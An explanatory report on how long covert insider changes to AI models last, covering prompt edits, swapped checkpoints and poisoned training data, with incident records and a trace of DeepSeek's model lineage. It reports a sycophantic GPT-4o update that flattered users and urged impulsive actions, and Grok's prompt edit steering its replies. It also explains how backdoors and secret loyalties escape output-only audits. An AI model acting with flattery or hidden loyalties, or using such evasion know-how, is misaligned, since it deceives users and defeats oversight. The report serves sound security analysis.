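# How long covert changes to AI models last: deployment edits, swapped checkpoints and poisoned training data

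## What can be altered, and what carries an alteration forward

Before the public uses a large AI model, engineers gather its training data, run the training, choose which saved version to release, and write the standing instructions that accompany every user's message. Someone with access to any of these steps could secretly change how the model behaves. A covert alteration is a change to a model's behaviour made without authorisation and meant to go unnoticed. In information security, such changes fall under integrity. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that the integrity of AI systems gets much less attention than the theft of models or the reliability of the service.

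Developers keep training their models and eventually replace them, so a covert alteration that ends with the next release is a smaller problem than one that passes into later models. How long an alteration lasts depends largely on the stage of development at which it was introduced and on what the developer later reuses.

Insiders are well placed to make a covert change to a model. Banerjee and Aarne consider employees recruited by a foreign intelligence service, as well as those who act from ideology or a personal grievance. They worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls, and junior engineers, who handle training data and weights every day.

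### How a model is made and released

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its network and that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers usually train a model. They first collect and clean a very large body of text and other material. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, they feed this material to the model for weeks or months, using tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but works poorly as an assistant.

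Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by adjusting the weights that pretraining produced, usually through a sequence of methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. In preference training, developers give the model pairs of answers and train it towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the outputs that developers want, as judged by people or by an automatic check such as whether code runs.

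Few developers other than the Allen Institute for AI publish how long each stage takes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a timetable for a model with 32 billion weights. On a cluster of 1,024 chips, about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the reasoning version. Pretraining took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine.

Throughout training, the team saved many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, and chose among them to arrive at the model that users get. Late in pretraining, it ran two training runs side by side, merged the results and tested them before choosing a final checkpoint. For supervised fine-tuning, it tried four settings in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours evaluating, merging and confirming the results.

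When developers release a model, they connect the chosen checkpoint to other software, add filters, and write a system prompt. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a system prompt as application-specific instructions from the model's developer or the application's designer. It typically comes before the user's input, and the system may treat it as more trusted. Editing the system prompt changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

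Developers often keep changing a model's weights after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers who continue fine-tuning a released model to avoid repeating pretraining, and whose models accumulate capabilities over successive rounds. When a developer retires a model, its successor may be the same weights with more training, a new model trained from scratch, or something in between.

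In an example of the first kind, the Olmo team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days after the initial release and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The team also used one base model for several products, including one that reasons at length and one that answers directly, so any flaw in the base model could have passed to all of them.

### Three ways in

A deployment change, the last on this path, is an edit to the system prompt or to other settings around the model. It takes effect without training and leaves the weights unchanged, so restoring the old prompt or settings ends it for every later conversation. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* describes a harmless example of such a setting, a "nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select until March 2026 and that relied partly on its own system prompt.

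In a checkpoint swap, the insider releases a checkpoint other than the approved one. Banerjee and Aarne describe an adversary who trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the legitimate weights with its weights. They prefer to defend against this by computing a checksum of the weights (a short fingerprint of the file), signing each checkpoint, and verifying where it came from at every stage. Restoring the approved checkpoint ends the swap, provided that nobody has built on the substitute. If someone had swapped the Olmo weights just before those 21 extra days of reinforcement learning, the whole run would have started from the wrong file, and restoring the released model would not have fixed its successor.

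An attacker can intervene at the very beginning by planting or changing training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish pretraining data, much of which comes from the open web where outsiders can tamper with it, from post-training data, which is mostly private and which an attacker can usually reach only from inside.

Deleting the planted examples does not change a model that has already trained on them. A full remedy requires removing the data and retiring or retraining everything that learned from it. The data can also be hard to find. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights with 250 documents each time. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

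The stage at which an alteration enters a model also determines how much training it must survive before it reaches users. An alteration from pretraining data must survive all of post-training, while one introduced in the final round of reinforcement learning is followed by no further training until the next update.

### Backdoors, dispositions and secret loyalties

Some alterations add a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. NIST notes that the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, because a common one would disrupt the model's ordinary work and make users suspicious.

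Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues used a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, so the rate was the percentage of triggered outputs that switched. They also measured how often the model stayed in English when the input had no trigger, and when it had only a string similar to the trigger. A backdoor that activates at random would fail both checks.

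Only someone who knows the trigger can calculate an attack success rate. Experimenters know it because they planted it, but a developer who suspects tampering generally doesn't, and so can't run the test behind a result such as "the rate fell to zero after retraining."

Other alterations need no cue because they change a model's dispositions, which are general tendencies such as preferences or habits of speech. Researchers measure these by asking ordinary questions and comparing the answers with those of an untouched model. Broad dispositions are easier to detect than backdoors, though they may still be hard to remove. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias straightforward to detect because an evaluator can repeatedly question the model on sensitive topics, whereas a backdoor can stay inactive throughout an evaluation.

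A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group, such as a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines the loyalty as one that nobody has disclosed to operators, auditors or users. It reports that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into openly available models, and that audits which examine only a model's outputs do not detect them.

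The definition of a secret loyalty covers more than pure dispositions. As Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises it, loyalties vary in how broadly they activate and how freely the model can choose its actions. At the narrow end, a fixed trigger leads to a fixed action, and the loyalty is really a backdoor that serves a beneficiary. At the broad end, the model needs no trigger and judges for itself when and how to help. Estimates of how long a loyalty would last need to account for this difference, because most of the evidence on triggers comes from different experiments than the evidence on dispositions.

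### Survival, inheritance and re-exposure

A new model can show the same strange behaviour as the one it replaced for several reasons, and an outside observer couldn't tell from the behaviour alone which reason applies.

The alteration may have survived, meaning it remained in the same weights after more training. In a small example, Souly and colleagues took a partly trained public model with 6.9 billion weights, added the language-switching backdoor until it worked almost every time, and then continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a different pace in each of the three versions they compared. They declined to say what set the pace because they had so few versions.

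Inheritance occurs when a new model picks up an alteration by learning from the altered model's outputs. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned a copy of a small open model to prefer owls and then had it continue number sequences. They discarded every sequence that contained anything except digits and punctuation, and trained fresh copies of the original model on the rest. When asked to choose an animal, the fresh copies mentioned owls in 55.6% of their answers, while the original model did so in none of 300. The altered model and the fresh copies started from identical weights, and earlier work suggests that this kind of transfer depends on the two models being closely matched.

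One reason developers train on model outputs is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who obtained highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Vo and colleagues add that developers generate synthetic data (training data written by a model) in bulk, refine models on their own outputs, and collect web pages that increasingly contain machine-written text. They call the resulting chain of models a lineage, a term that also covers chains in which the weights or the training data pass from one model to the next.

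A developer who trains a successor on conversations recorded while an edited prompt was in force might carry part of the edit into the new weights, even if the original prompt has long since been restored. According to Vo and colleagues, most earlier experiments on this kind of transfer gave the teacher model its trait through a system prompt or by steering its internal activity, without fine-tuning it. Some of those traits still reached the student, though in a model of the type Vo and colleagues used, only certain animal preferences did. There is no public case of an insider's edit being passed on this way.

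In re-exposure, the developer trains the old and new models on the same poisoned data, and each acquires the alteration independently. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained their 7-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight models on the same mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Neither model was derived from the other, but a document planted in that mix could have reached both. Training of the larger model stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, so it would have missed about 7% of the mix.

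Public data can spread the problem further. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, a lone outsider who worked openly enough to take credit for putting text into public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 then trained on that text, which let users get around its safety restrictions. Other developers who collected the same repositories may also have the text in their training data.

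The three routes do not open the same channels:

| Route | Survival | Inheritance | Re-exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment change | No, the weights never change | Possible, if outputs from the period become training data | Not through data, though someone may copy the edited prompt to the new model |
| Checkpoint swap | Possible, if the developer trains the substitute further | Possible, if the substitute's outputs become training data | Only if the data behind the substitute also sits in the developer's own datasets |
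| Poisoned data | Possible | Possible | Likely, as long as the data stays in use |

Survival, inheritance and re-exposure each require different evidence. To show survival, a researcher tests the same weights before and after further training. Showing inheritance requires a new model that was never trained on the original poisoned data, plus a comparison model that learned from an unaltered teacher. Vo and colleagues included such a comparison, because otherwise the training procedure itself could have explained a model's liking for owls. Showing re-exposure mostly requires records of which datasets went into which models. The remedies also differ. If a developer blames survival and goes back to an older checkpoint, but the cause is a poisoned dataset, the behaviour will return when the next training run uses that dataset.

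### Why the evidence is indirect

No public case shows an insider's hidden alteration passing through several generations of models. One reason is that a successful hidden alteration stays out of the public record. Another, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that outsiders know little about how developers build most advanced models, and least about systems that companies use only internally. Several kinds of evidence bear on the question, but none fully answers it.

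Incident records, which cover unauthorised prompt edits and releases that developers had to withdraw, give actual durations, but only for changes that somebody noticed. Developers' documents, such as the Olmo report, show which weights, data and outputs pass from one model to the next. Harmful changes could spread this way, but the documents don't establish whether any have. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one accidental change, a tendency to use creature words that grew over successive models and that nobody had tried to hide.

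Controlled experiments come closest to measuring durability directly, because the researchers know exactly what they planted and can compare against a clean model. However, these experiments are small. The largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained themselves had 13 billion weights, Vo and colleagues worked with 7 billion, and in both cases the training was far shorter and simpler than a commercial developer's. Mathematical analysis can explain why an alteration fades under stated assumptions, but it applies to real training only as far as those assumptions hold there. Threat models estimate what an attacker would probably do, based on the attacker's access and motives. Banerjee and Aarne, for example, rate insider attacks as moderately likely by weighing legal deterrents against ease of access, with no count of past cases to check the rating against.

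## Incident records: how long prompt edits and released models stayed in force

A prompt edit ends as soon as someone restores the old prompt, so how long it lasts depends mostly on how quickly somebody notices it. The public example with the best-documented timing lasted a few hours. It involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X when users tag it.

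### Grok's prompt edits

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of the supposed genocide and of an anti-apartheid song. xAI later blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt on X. According to its statement, which 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces, someone made the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

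The start is therefore known almost to the minute, but the end is less certain. 404 Media reported that the behaviour went on for a few hours, and Platformer that it stopped within a few hours and that many of the replies were deleted. Both accounts describe what users could see, which gives a reasonable but inexact estimate of when the instruction was removed. xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day.

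The edit may also have had effects that the press did not count. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok had questioned the historical consensus on how many people were killed in the Holocaust, and that xAI had not said whether the same edit was responsible.

The May edit is a poor model for a covert alteration because its effects were so easy to notice. It did get around the company's controls: BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* attributes it to an employee and reports that it skipped the normal code review. But an instruction that makes a chatbot talk about South Africa to baseball fans, in public, could hardly stay secret. An edit that changed only the answers to a few rarely asked questions would have drawn far fewer complaints, and nothing about the Grok case suggests that anyone would have found it within hours.

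xAI had given the same explanation for an earlier incident in February 2025, according to The Decoder, so it blamed two of that year's three well-known Grok incidents on an unauthorised change to the prompt. The third was different. In July, xAI reversed prompt changes after Grok produced racist responses, and those changes were the company's own. A company that regrets its own edit knows what it changed and when. After an unauthorised edit, somebody first has to discover that the running prompt differs from the approved one, and that search is the part an insider could hope to prolong.

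After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company did not say what had happened to the people involved. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a strange instruction only if the published text matches the one in use, and an insider could edit the live copy without changing the public one.

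Deleting the replies may also have kept some of them out of later models' training text, though news stories had already quoted a few.

### An update that OpenAI withdrew

The closest public parallel to a checkpoint swap is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released openly on 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

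The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the rollback had started "last night" and was complete for free users, and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). The rollback thus began three days after the release did, and free users had the older model back after about four days.

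OpenAI spent most of that time noticing the problem and deciding what to do. It then replaced the model for its free users overnight, in a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It could do this because it ran the model on its own servers and had kept the previous version. A developer in the same position who discovered a swapped checkpoint could probably restore the right one about as fast. Discovering the swap would be harder, because sycophancy shows up in ordinary conversation and users complained about it, but users who don't know a backdoor's trigger would have nothing to complain about.

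The rollback did not fix the cause. According to The Decoder (2025), OpenAI blamed its training process, which had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" signals. The company said it would also refine its core training techniques and system prompts. Without those changes, the next update might have gone wrong in the same way.

### How long a checkpoint serves when nobody withdraws it

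OpenAI withdrew a bad GPT-4o update after a few days because people noticed it. A simple estimate for a swap that nobody notices is that it lasts until the developer's next release, but it could end sooner or last much longer.

The time between a model's release and its retirement can overstate how long a swapped checkpoint would last, because developers sometimes replace the weights behind a name without changing the name. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates in the year or so since its launch. Any of these updates could have accidentally removed a swapped checkpoint, unless OpenAI had built the update on that checkpoint.

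More often the estimate is too short, because old models stay in service beside new ones. Developers offer their models through applications like ChatGPT and through an API, a paid service that lets other companies' software call the model directly. They can retire the same model from one many months before the other. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publish retirement dates for their APIs and put a date in the name of most versions, which makes it possible to count days of service. The date in the name may differ slightly from the day of public release, so the counts below could be off by a week or so.

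Claude Opus 4 is dated 14 May 2025, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists its retirement date as 15 June 2026, 397 days later. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.1, is dated 5 August 2025, so the older model remained available for 314 days after that date. Assuming that a swap lasts only until the next release would have given an estimate of 83 days.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 is due to stay in the API much longer than it stayed in ChatGPT. The API version dates from 13 November 2025. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the model left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, after 118 days. According to OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns, the API version is scheduled to run until 1 April 2027, a total of 504 days. Someone who looked only at ChatGPT would miss more than three-quarters of that period. The ChatGPT and API versions may not be the same file, so a swap in one would not necessarily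 affect the other.

OpenAI sometimes removes a model from the API before removing it from ChatGPT. The Decoder (2026) reported that GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT until June 2026. OpenAI had removed it from the API well before that.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) dates the model's release to 23 April 2026, with API access from the following day. On 18 November, 209 days after its release, GPT-5.5 was not on the list of planned API shutdowns, although endoflife.date, a community-run tracker, had recorded several newer OpenAI models, including two versions of GPT-6.2 released the day before. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. GPT-5.5 should remain in the API until at least the middle of May 2027, more than a year after its release.

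Some versions last far longer. One API version of GPT-4o, dated 6 August 2024, will shut down on 14 January 2027, after 891 days. Anthropic kept Claude Haiku 3 available for 774 days, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 for 365 days each. In its advice to users on adapting to new models, Anthropic says it has historically deprecated most models around a year after release. Deprecation here means announcing that a model will be retired, and the model keeps working for at least another 60 days.

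Customer requests can also delay a model's retirement. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it because some subscribers said they needed more time to move their work over. It later set the model's retirement from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). If a withdrawn model had been covertly altered, users asking for its return would unknowingly be asking for the alteration too.

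A model may remain available after its official retirement date. Amazon and Google run some Claude models on their own platforms and set their own retirement schedules for them. OpenAI sometimes lets customers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Customers who have fine-tuned an OpenAI model can keep using their version until OpenAI retires the base model, so if the base model's weights were altered, their version was built on altered weights too. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its old models long term and hopes to make them publicly available again someday. If one of those stored files were an undetected substitute, making that model available again would bring back the alteration.

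The developer of an open-weights model, which anyone can download, can't enforce a retirement date. It can publish a corrected file and ask people to switch, but it can't change or delete the copies on other people's machines or the models others have built from them, so an altered model could stay in use for as long as somebody finds it useful. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute made this point about the GPT-4o update, saying that OpenAI could not have rolled it back if the model had been open. He is a commentator and offered no measurements, but the argument hardly depends on them.

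### Tampering with training

The other route, through training, has left two cases on the public record. In neither did anyone show that a released model behaved differently.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, accuses a doctoral intern surnamed Tian, who worked in its commercial technology team, of tampering with code in June and July 2024 to disrupt a model training project. His alleged motive was dissatisfaction with how the company had allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). ByteDance dismissed him in August and later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus expenses and a public apology. A court in Beijing accepted the case on 25 November, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*.

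If ByteDance's dates are right, the tampering went on for at most 61 days, from the start of June to the end of July. That is how long the intern was active, and it is little guide to how long an altered model would last, because he allegedly set out to obstruct training rather than to give a model hidden behaviour. ByteDance said the interference had affected a research project but not its commercial projects or large language models. Posts on Chinese social media had claimed much greater damage, and ByteDance called such reports exaggerated, according to Chen in the *South China Morning Post*. No independent investigation has settled who was right.

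Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance confirmed the dismissal in October, after the claims had spread online. So the company had known for about two months, and the public learned of the case only because of rumours.

The second case involves one of the contractors whom developers hire to compare or score a model's answers for preference training. The contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random.

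The contractor doubted that this made much difference. Hundreds of other people were rating answers too, they said in the longer quotation in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, "but it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse." The doubt seems reasonable. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted all taught a model the same response to a rare trigger, and little else in the training data contradicted them. A contractor's bad choices on miscellaneous questions have nothing in common except being bad, and honest raters are judging the same kinds of question, so dilution ought to work much better against them. If several people rate each pair of answers, the others may outvote the saboteur.

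To work out when the effect of those ratings ended, an investigator would first need to know who the contractor was, which Cox's article doesn't reveal, and then find every rating they had submitted for every company. The contractor chose badly on purpose only some of the time, so those ratings would still be mixed with honest and careless ones. The investigator would then have to learn which training runs had used the ratings, which models those runs produced, and whether any developer had kept the ratings to train later models.

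A company with complete records might manage all this and remove the contractor's ratings from its data, and it would then know when the exposure ended. To know when the effect ended, it would also have to show that the ratings had changed a model at all, probably by retraining the model without them and comparing the two. Few companies would pay for that to investigate one unreliable rater. In practice, nobody can tell when this change ended, and people outside the companies can't tell when it began either.

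The checks that Cox describes look for contractors using AI, which the companies that supply contractors to OpenAI forbid. Reviewers watch for signs such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and suspiciously fast completion. One contractor said that people break the rule "all the time" and lose their jobs for it. A careful saboteur who read every answer and took a normal amount of time would show none of these signs. Contractors who break the rule may also be feeding another model's judgements into the training data without the developer's knowledge, which would mean the developer's model was unintentionally learning from the other model's outputs on a small scale.

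The table lists these cases alongside the service lives of ordinary models. Where a company has announced a future end date, the count runs to that date.

| Change or model | Start | End | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok prompt edit, which xAI called unauthorised | 14 May 2025, about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time | Same day, going by what users saw | A few hours |
| GPT-4o update in ChatGPT, an authorised release | 25 April 2025 | Rollback began on 28 April | 3 days to the start of the rollback, about 4 for free users |
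| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 397 days |
| GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT | 13 November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 118 days |
| GPT-5.1 in the API | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 (planned) | 504 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | No API shutdown announced by 18 November 2026 | At least 209 days |
| GPT-4o, API version of August 2024 | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 891 days |
| ByteDance intern's alleged tampering | June 2024 | July 2024 | At most 61 days of activity; effect on any released model denied |
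| Contractor's deliberately bad ratings | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Why the recorded incidents are probably too short

The first two rows of the table run from hours to days, and the service lives run from months to years. Grok's edit and the GPT-4o update had effects that were obvious to ordinary users, which is why their lengths are known and also why the companies ended them quickly. Their short durations therefore do not show that alterations usually last hours. An alteration that nobody noticed would not appear in the table, however long it lasted.

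A simple calculation illustrates how large this bias could be. Suppose an altered model stays in service for T days unless somebody notices the alteration, and the chance of that happening is constant at a rate h per day. The average time in force is then (1 − e^(−hT)) / h. If T is 397 days, the service life of Claude Opus 4, and h is 0.001, the average is about 328 days, and roughly two-thirds of the alterations are still undiscovered when the model retires. The discovered third would last about 185 days on average, so anyone who studied only those cases would put the average at little more than half its true value.

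No one knows the real discovery rate. It would vary with how often the behaviour appears, and might jump when the developer runs an audit or an employee reports a colleague. A backdoor with a well-chosen trigger could have a rate close to zero, in which case how long it lasted would depend almost entirely on how long the model stayed in service. Retirement dates are therefore a better guide than the incidents to how long an unnoticed swap would last, because they don't depend on anyone finding the alteration. Prompt edits have no such schedule, since developers don't generally announce when they will next rewrite a prompt. An unnoticed edit might disappear in an unrelated revision the following week, or engineers might copy it from one version to the next for years.

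An incident has to be disclosed as well as discovered to appear in this record. ByteDance said nothing publicly for about two months after it dismissed its intern, and the contractor's sabotage became public because the contractor described it to a journalist. Both unauthorised prompt edits come from one company, whose chatbot posts its replies in public, where strangers can compare them. An equally strange edit to an assistant that people use in private conversations could take longer to attract attention.

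## Developers' documents: which weights, datasets and model outputs are reused

When a developer retires a model, customers lose access to it, but the developer still has its weights, its training data and a large stock of text that the model wrote. The developer can use any of these to build the replacement, which may then inherit any covert alteration they contain. Technical reports and model cards (shorter documents published alongside a model) show which of these materials developers reuse, and so which routes an alteration could take into the next model.

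DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its models' weights along with reports on how it trained them. Outsiders can trace its releases since December 2024 from one model to the next.

### Earlier checkpoints as starting points

A developer that starts from an existing base model can skip pretraining, which took up most of the Olmo team's schedule, but also inherits whatever else the old weights contain.

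The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with a changed architecture, more weights and more training text than DeepSeek's previous model, V2. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The resulting base model, V3-Base, supplied the starting weights for the company's main releases over the following year.

One of these was R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek trained both R1 and an experimental precursor, R1-Zero, on top of V3-Base, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of the model, DeepSeek first produced R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned a model on worked reasoning, some of which R1-Zero had written, and trained that model further with reinforcement learning. Finally, it went back to V3-Base, fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others,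 and did another round of reinforcement learning that included safety training.

DeepSeek went back to V3-Base after the middle stages of R1's development, so it would have discarded any weights tampered with in those stages. The tampering could then have affected R1 only if the 800,000 examples included some written by the middle-stage models. An alteration in V3-Base itself would have been present both at the beginning and at the restart.

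DeepSeek used V3-Base again for V3.1. The company upgraded its online service to the new model on the evening of 20 August 2025, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open sources new V3.1 model* (2025), and API customers could keep calling it in the same way.

DeepSeek made V3.1's base model by training the original V3 checkpoint on many more long documents, so that it could handle longer inputs. The V3.1 model card gives the amounts as 630 billion tokens in one phase and 209 billion in another, which together come to less than 6% of V3's original pretraining data. To reach V3.1's users, an alteration in V3-Base would have had to survive this additional pretraining and a new round of post-training. V3.1 could either reason at length or answer directly, two jobs that DeepSeek had previously split between R1 and V3.

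DeepSeek next changed the architecture. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input, and DeepSeek wanted a version that needs less computation because it consults only selected parts of a long text. *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* (2025) describes adding this mechanism to V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1, and continuing to train it instead of pretraining a new model. DeepSeek called the result an intermediate step towards its next architecture. A new architecture is therefore poor evidence that a model was pretrained from scratch.

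The full V3.2 followed in December 2025 with the same design. In its model card, DeepSeek (2026) describes V3.2 as V3.1-Terminus plus the new attention mechanism, added through continued training. The card lists "N/A" under "model dependencies", possibly because the company took that field to mean other companies' models. Someone who read only that field would conclude that V3.2 was not built on an earlier model, although its weights can be traced back a year.

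The table lists the models in the line in order. The exact dates from September 2025 onwards, except the one for V4.1-Flash, come from the news page of DeepSeek (2026).

| Release | Date | Where its weights came from |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | New, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens |
| R1 | January 2025 | V3-Base |
| V3.1 | 20 August 2025 | V3-Base, after 839 billion more tokens |
| V3.1-Terminus | 22 September 2025 | An update of V3.1 |
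| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, with continued training |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, with continued training |
| V4-Flash and V4-Pro (preview) | 24 April 2026 | New, pretrained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | New, pretrained on 45 trillion tokens |

V3-Base was thus the foundation of DeepSeek's newest models for about 16 months, until V4 appeared. That is longer than Claude Opus 4 stayed in service, and it covers six of the releases in the table. Service life measures how long an unnoticed swap of a released model lasts, but it underestimates how long a change to a base model can last. The 16 months shouldn't serve as a general estimate, because they reflect one company's experience with one base model, and DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash after only about five months with a model that had new weights.

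V4 could hardly have used V3.2's weights directly, because V3.2 had 671 billion, while V4-Flash had 284 billion and V4-Pro 1.6 trillion, arranged differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes pretraining both V4 models from the beginning of a new training schedule. V4 did keep much else from V3, including parts of the design, most of the software that runs the model for users, and, with a few additions, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If an insider had altered that software, V4 could have been affected even though its weights were new.

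DeepSeek also trained V4.1-Flash from scratch, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), but it had already trained the model's vision encoder, a smaller network that turns images into numbers the main model can use. For part of the encoder's training, DeepSeek attached it to a language model with 4 billion weights and trained it on 236 billion tokens of captions, charts and similar material. DeepSeek then discarded the small language model and used the encoder in pretraining V4.1-Flash. Someone checking where a "from scratch" model came from would therefore need to ask about each component.

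Developers also reuse old weights while developing a single model. During reinforcement learning for V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek ran separate training runs in which the model worked with different sets of tools, merged checkpoints from those runs to combine their gains, and started the next runs from the merged weights. If an insider had swapped one checkpoint before a merge, the substitute would have contributed to the merged weights.

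### When the old weights come from another company

Some developers start from weights that another organisation trained. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), Cursor then continued pretraining the model, briefly fine-tuned it with supervised learning, and ran large-scale reinforcement learning on agent tasks, in which the model uses tools to do jobs such as editing files and running code.

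Cursor controlled all of that later training but not the training Moonshot had already done, so an insider at Moonshot might have been able to alter Cursor's product without working at Cursor. There is no sign that anyone did. Zhan and colleagues give another example of building on an existing model, WebRL, in which researchers turned Llama models into agents that operate websites.

DeepSeek's own models have become starting points in the same way. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a project that trained V4-Flash and V4-Pro further on a specialised set of problems, within about three months of their release. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised V4-Pro's average score on those problems from 70.16% to 76.74%. The team also ran five general benchmarks to check for lost ability. Four scores stayed the same or rose, and the fifth fell by 0.13 percentage points.

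Teams that adapt a model choose it for what it can already do, so they design their training to keep its general abilities. They have no list of hidden behaviour they would want to remove, though some of it might disappear as a side effect.

Publishing the weights makes this kind of reuse easy to do but hard to count. DeepSeek released V3.1 under the MIT licence, which permits modification. Its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, recorded 229,363 downloads in one month. Many of those downloads were probably repeats or automated, and nobody knows how many people trained the weights further.

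### Datasets that serve more than one model

New models are often trained on old data. DeepSeek built V4's pretraining corpus by extending V3's with long documents such as scientific papers, more text in other languages, and records of models acting as agents. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion, so V3's text would make up a little under half of V4-Flash's total if all of it were used once. The real share could be quite different, because DeepSeek keeps revising its filters and these totals can include repeated passes over the same text.

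A document planted in V3's corpus could therefore have reached both V4 models and so outlasted the 16 months in which V3-Base was in use.

Repeating documents within a run can add to the exposure. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek combined a text collection with a collection of documents that contained images. Some documents were in both, and for these the engineers kept the version with images and used the larger of the two repetition counts. A planted document in both collections would have had more chances to influence the model than its share of the stored files would suggest.

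Each new corpus also goes through new filters, which give the developer another chance to remove harmful material. For V4, DeepSeek removed web pages that looked batch-generated or templated. It did this to avoid model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when models learn from too much machine-written text. The filter might also have removed a set of nearly identical planted documents, but it probably would have missed a handful of varied, well-written ones.

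Developers also reuse post-training data. DeepSeek reports that it reused non-reasoning data from V3's fine-tuning set to train R1. About 200,000 of the 800,000 examples in R1's main fine-tuning stage did not involve reasoning, though not all of them necessarily came from V3's set. If someone had corrupted the shared examples for V3, R1 would have been trained on them too, even though DeepSeek restarted R1's fine-tuning from V3-Base.

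Organisations reuse datasets that open projects publish. A Google DeepMind interpretability team trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 random prompts from the mixture that the Allen Institute for AI had used for supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3. The team wanted to find out which part of post-training gives Gemini certain unwanted habits.

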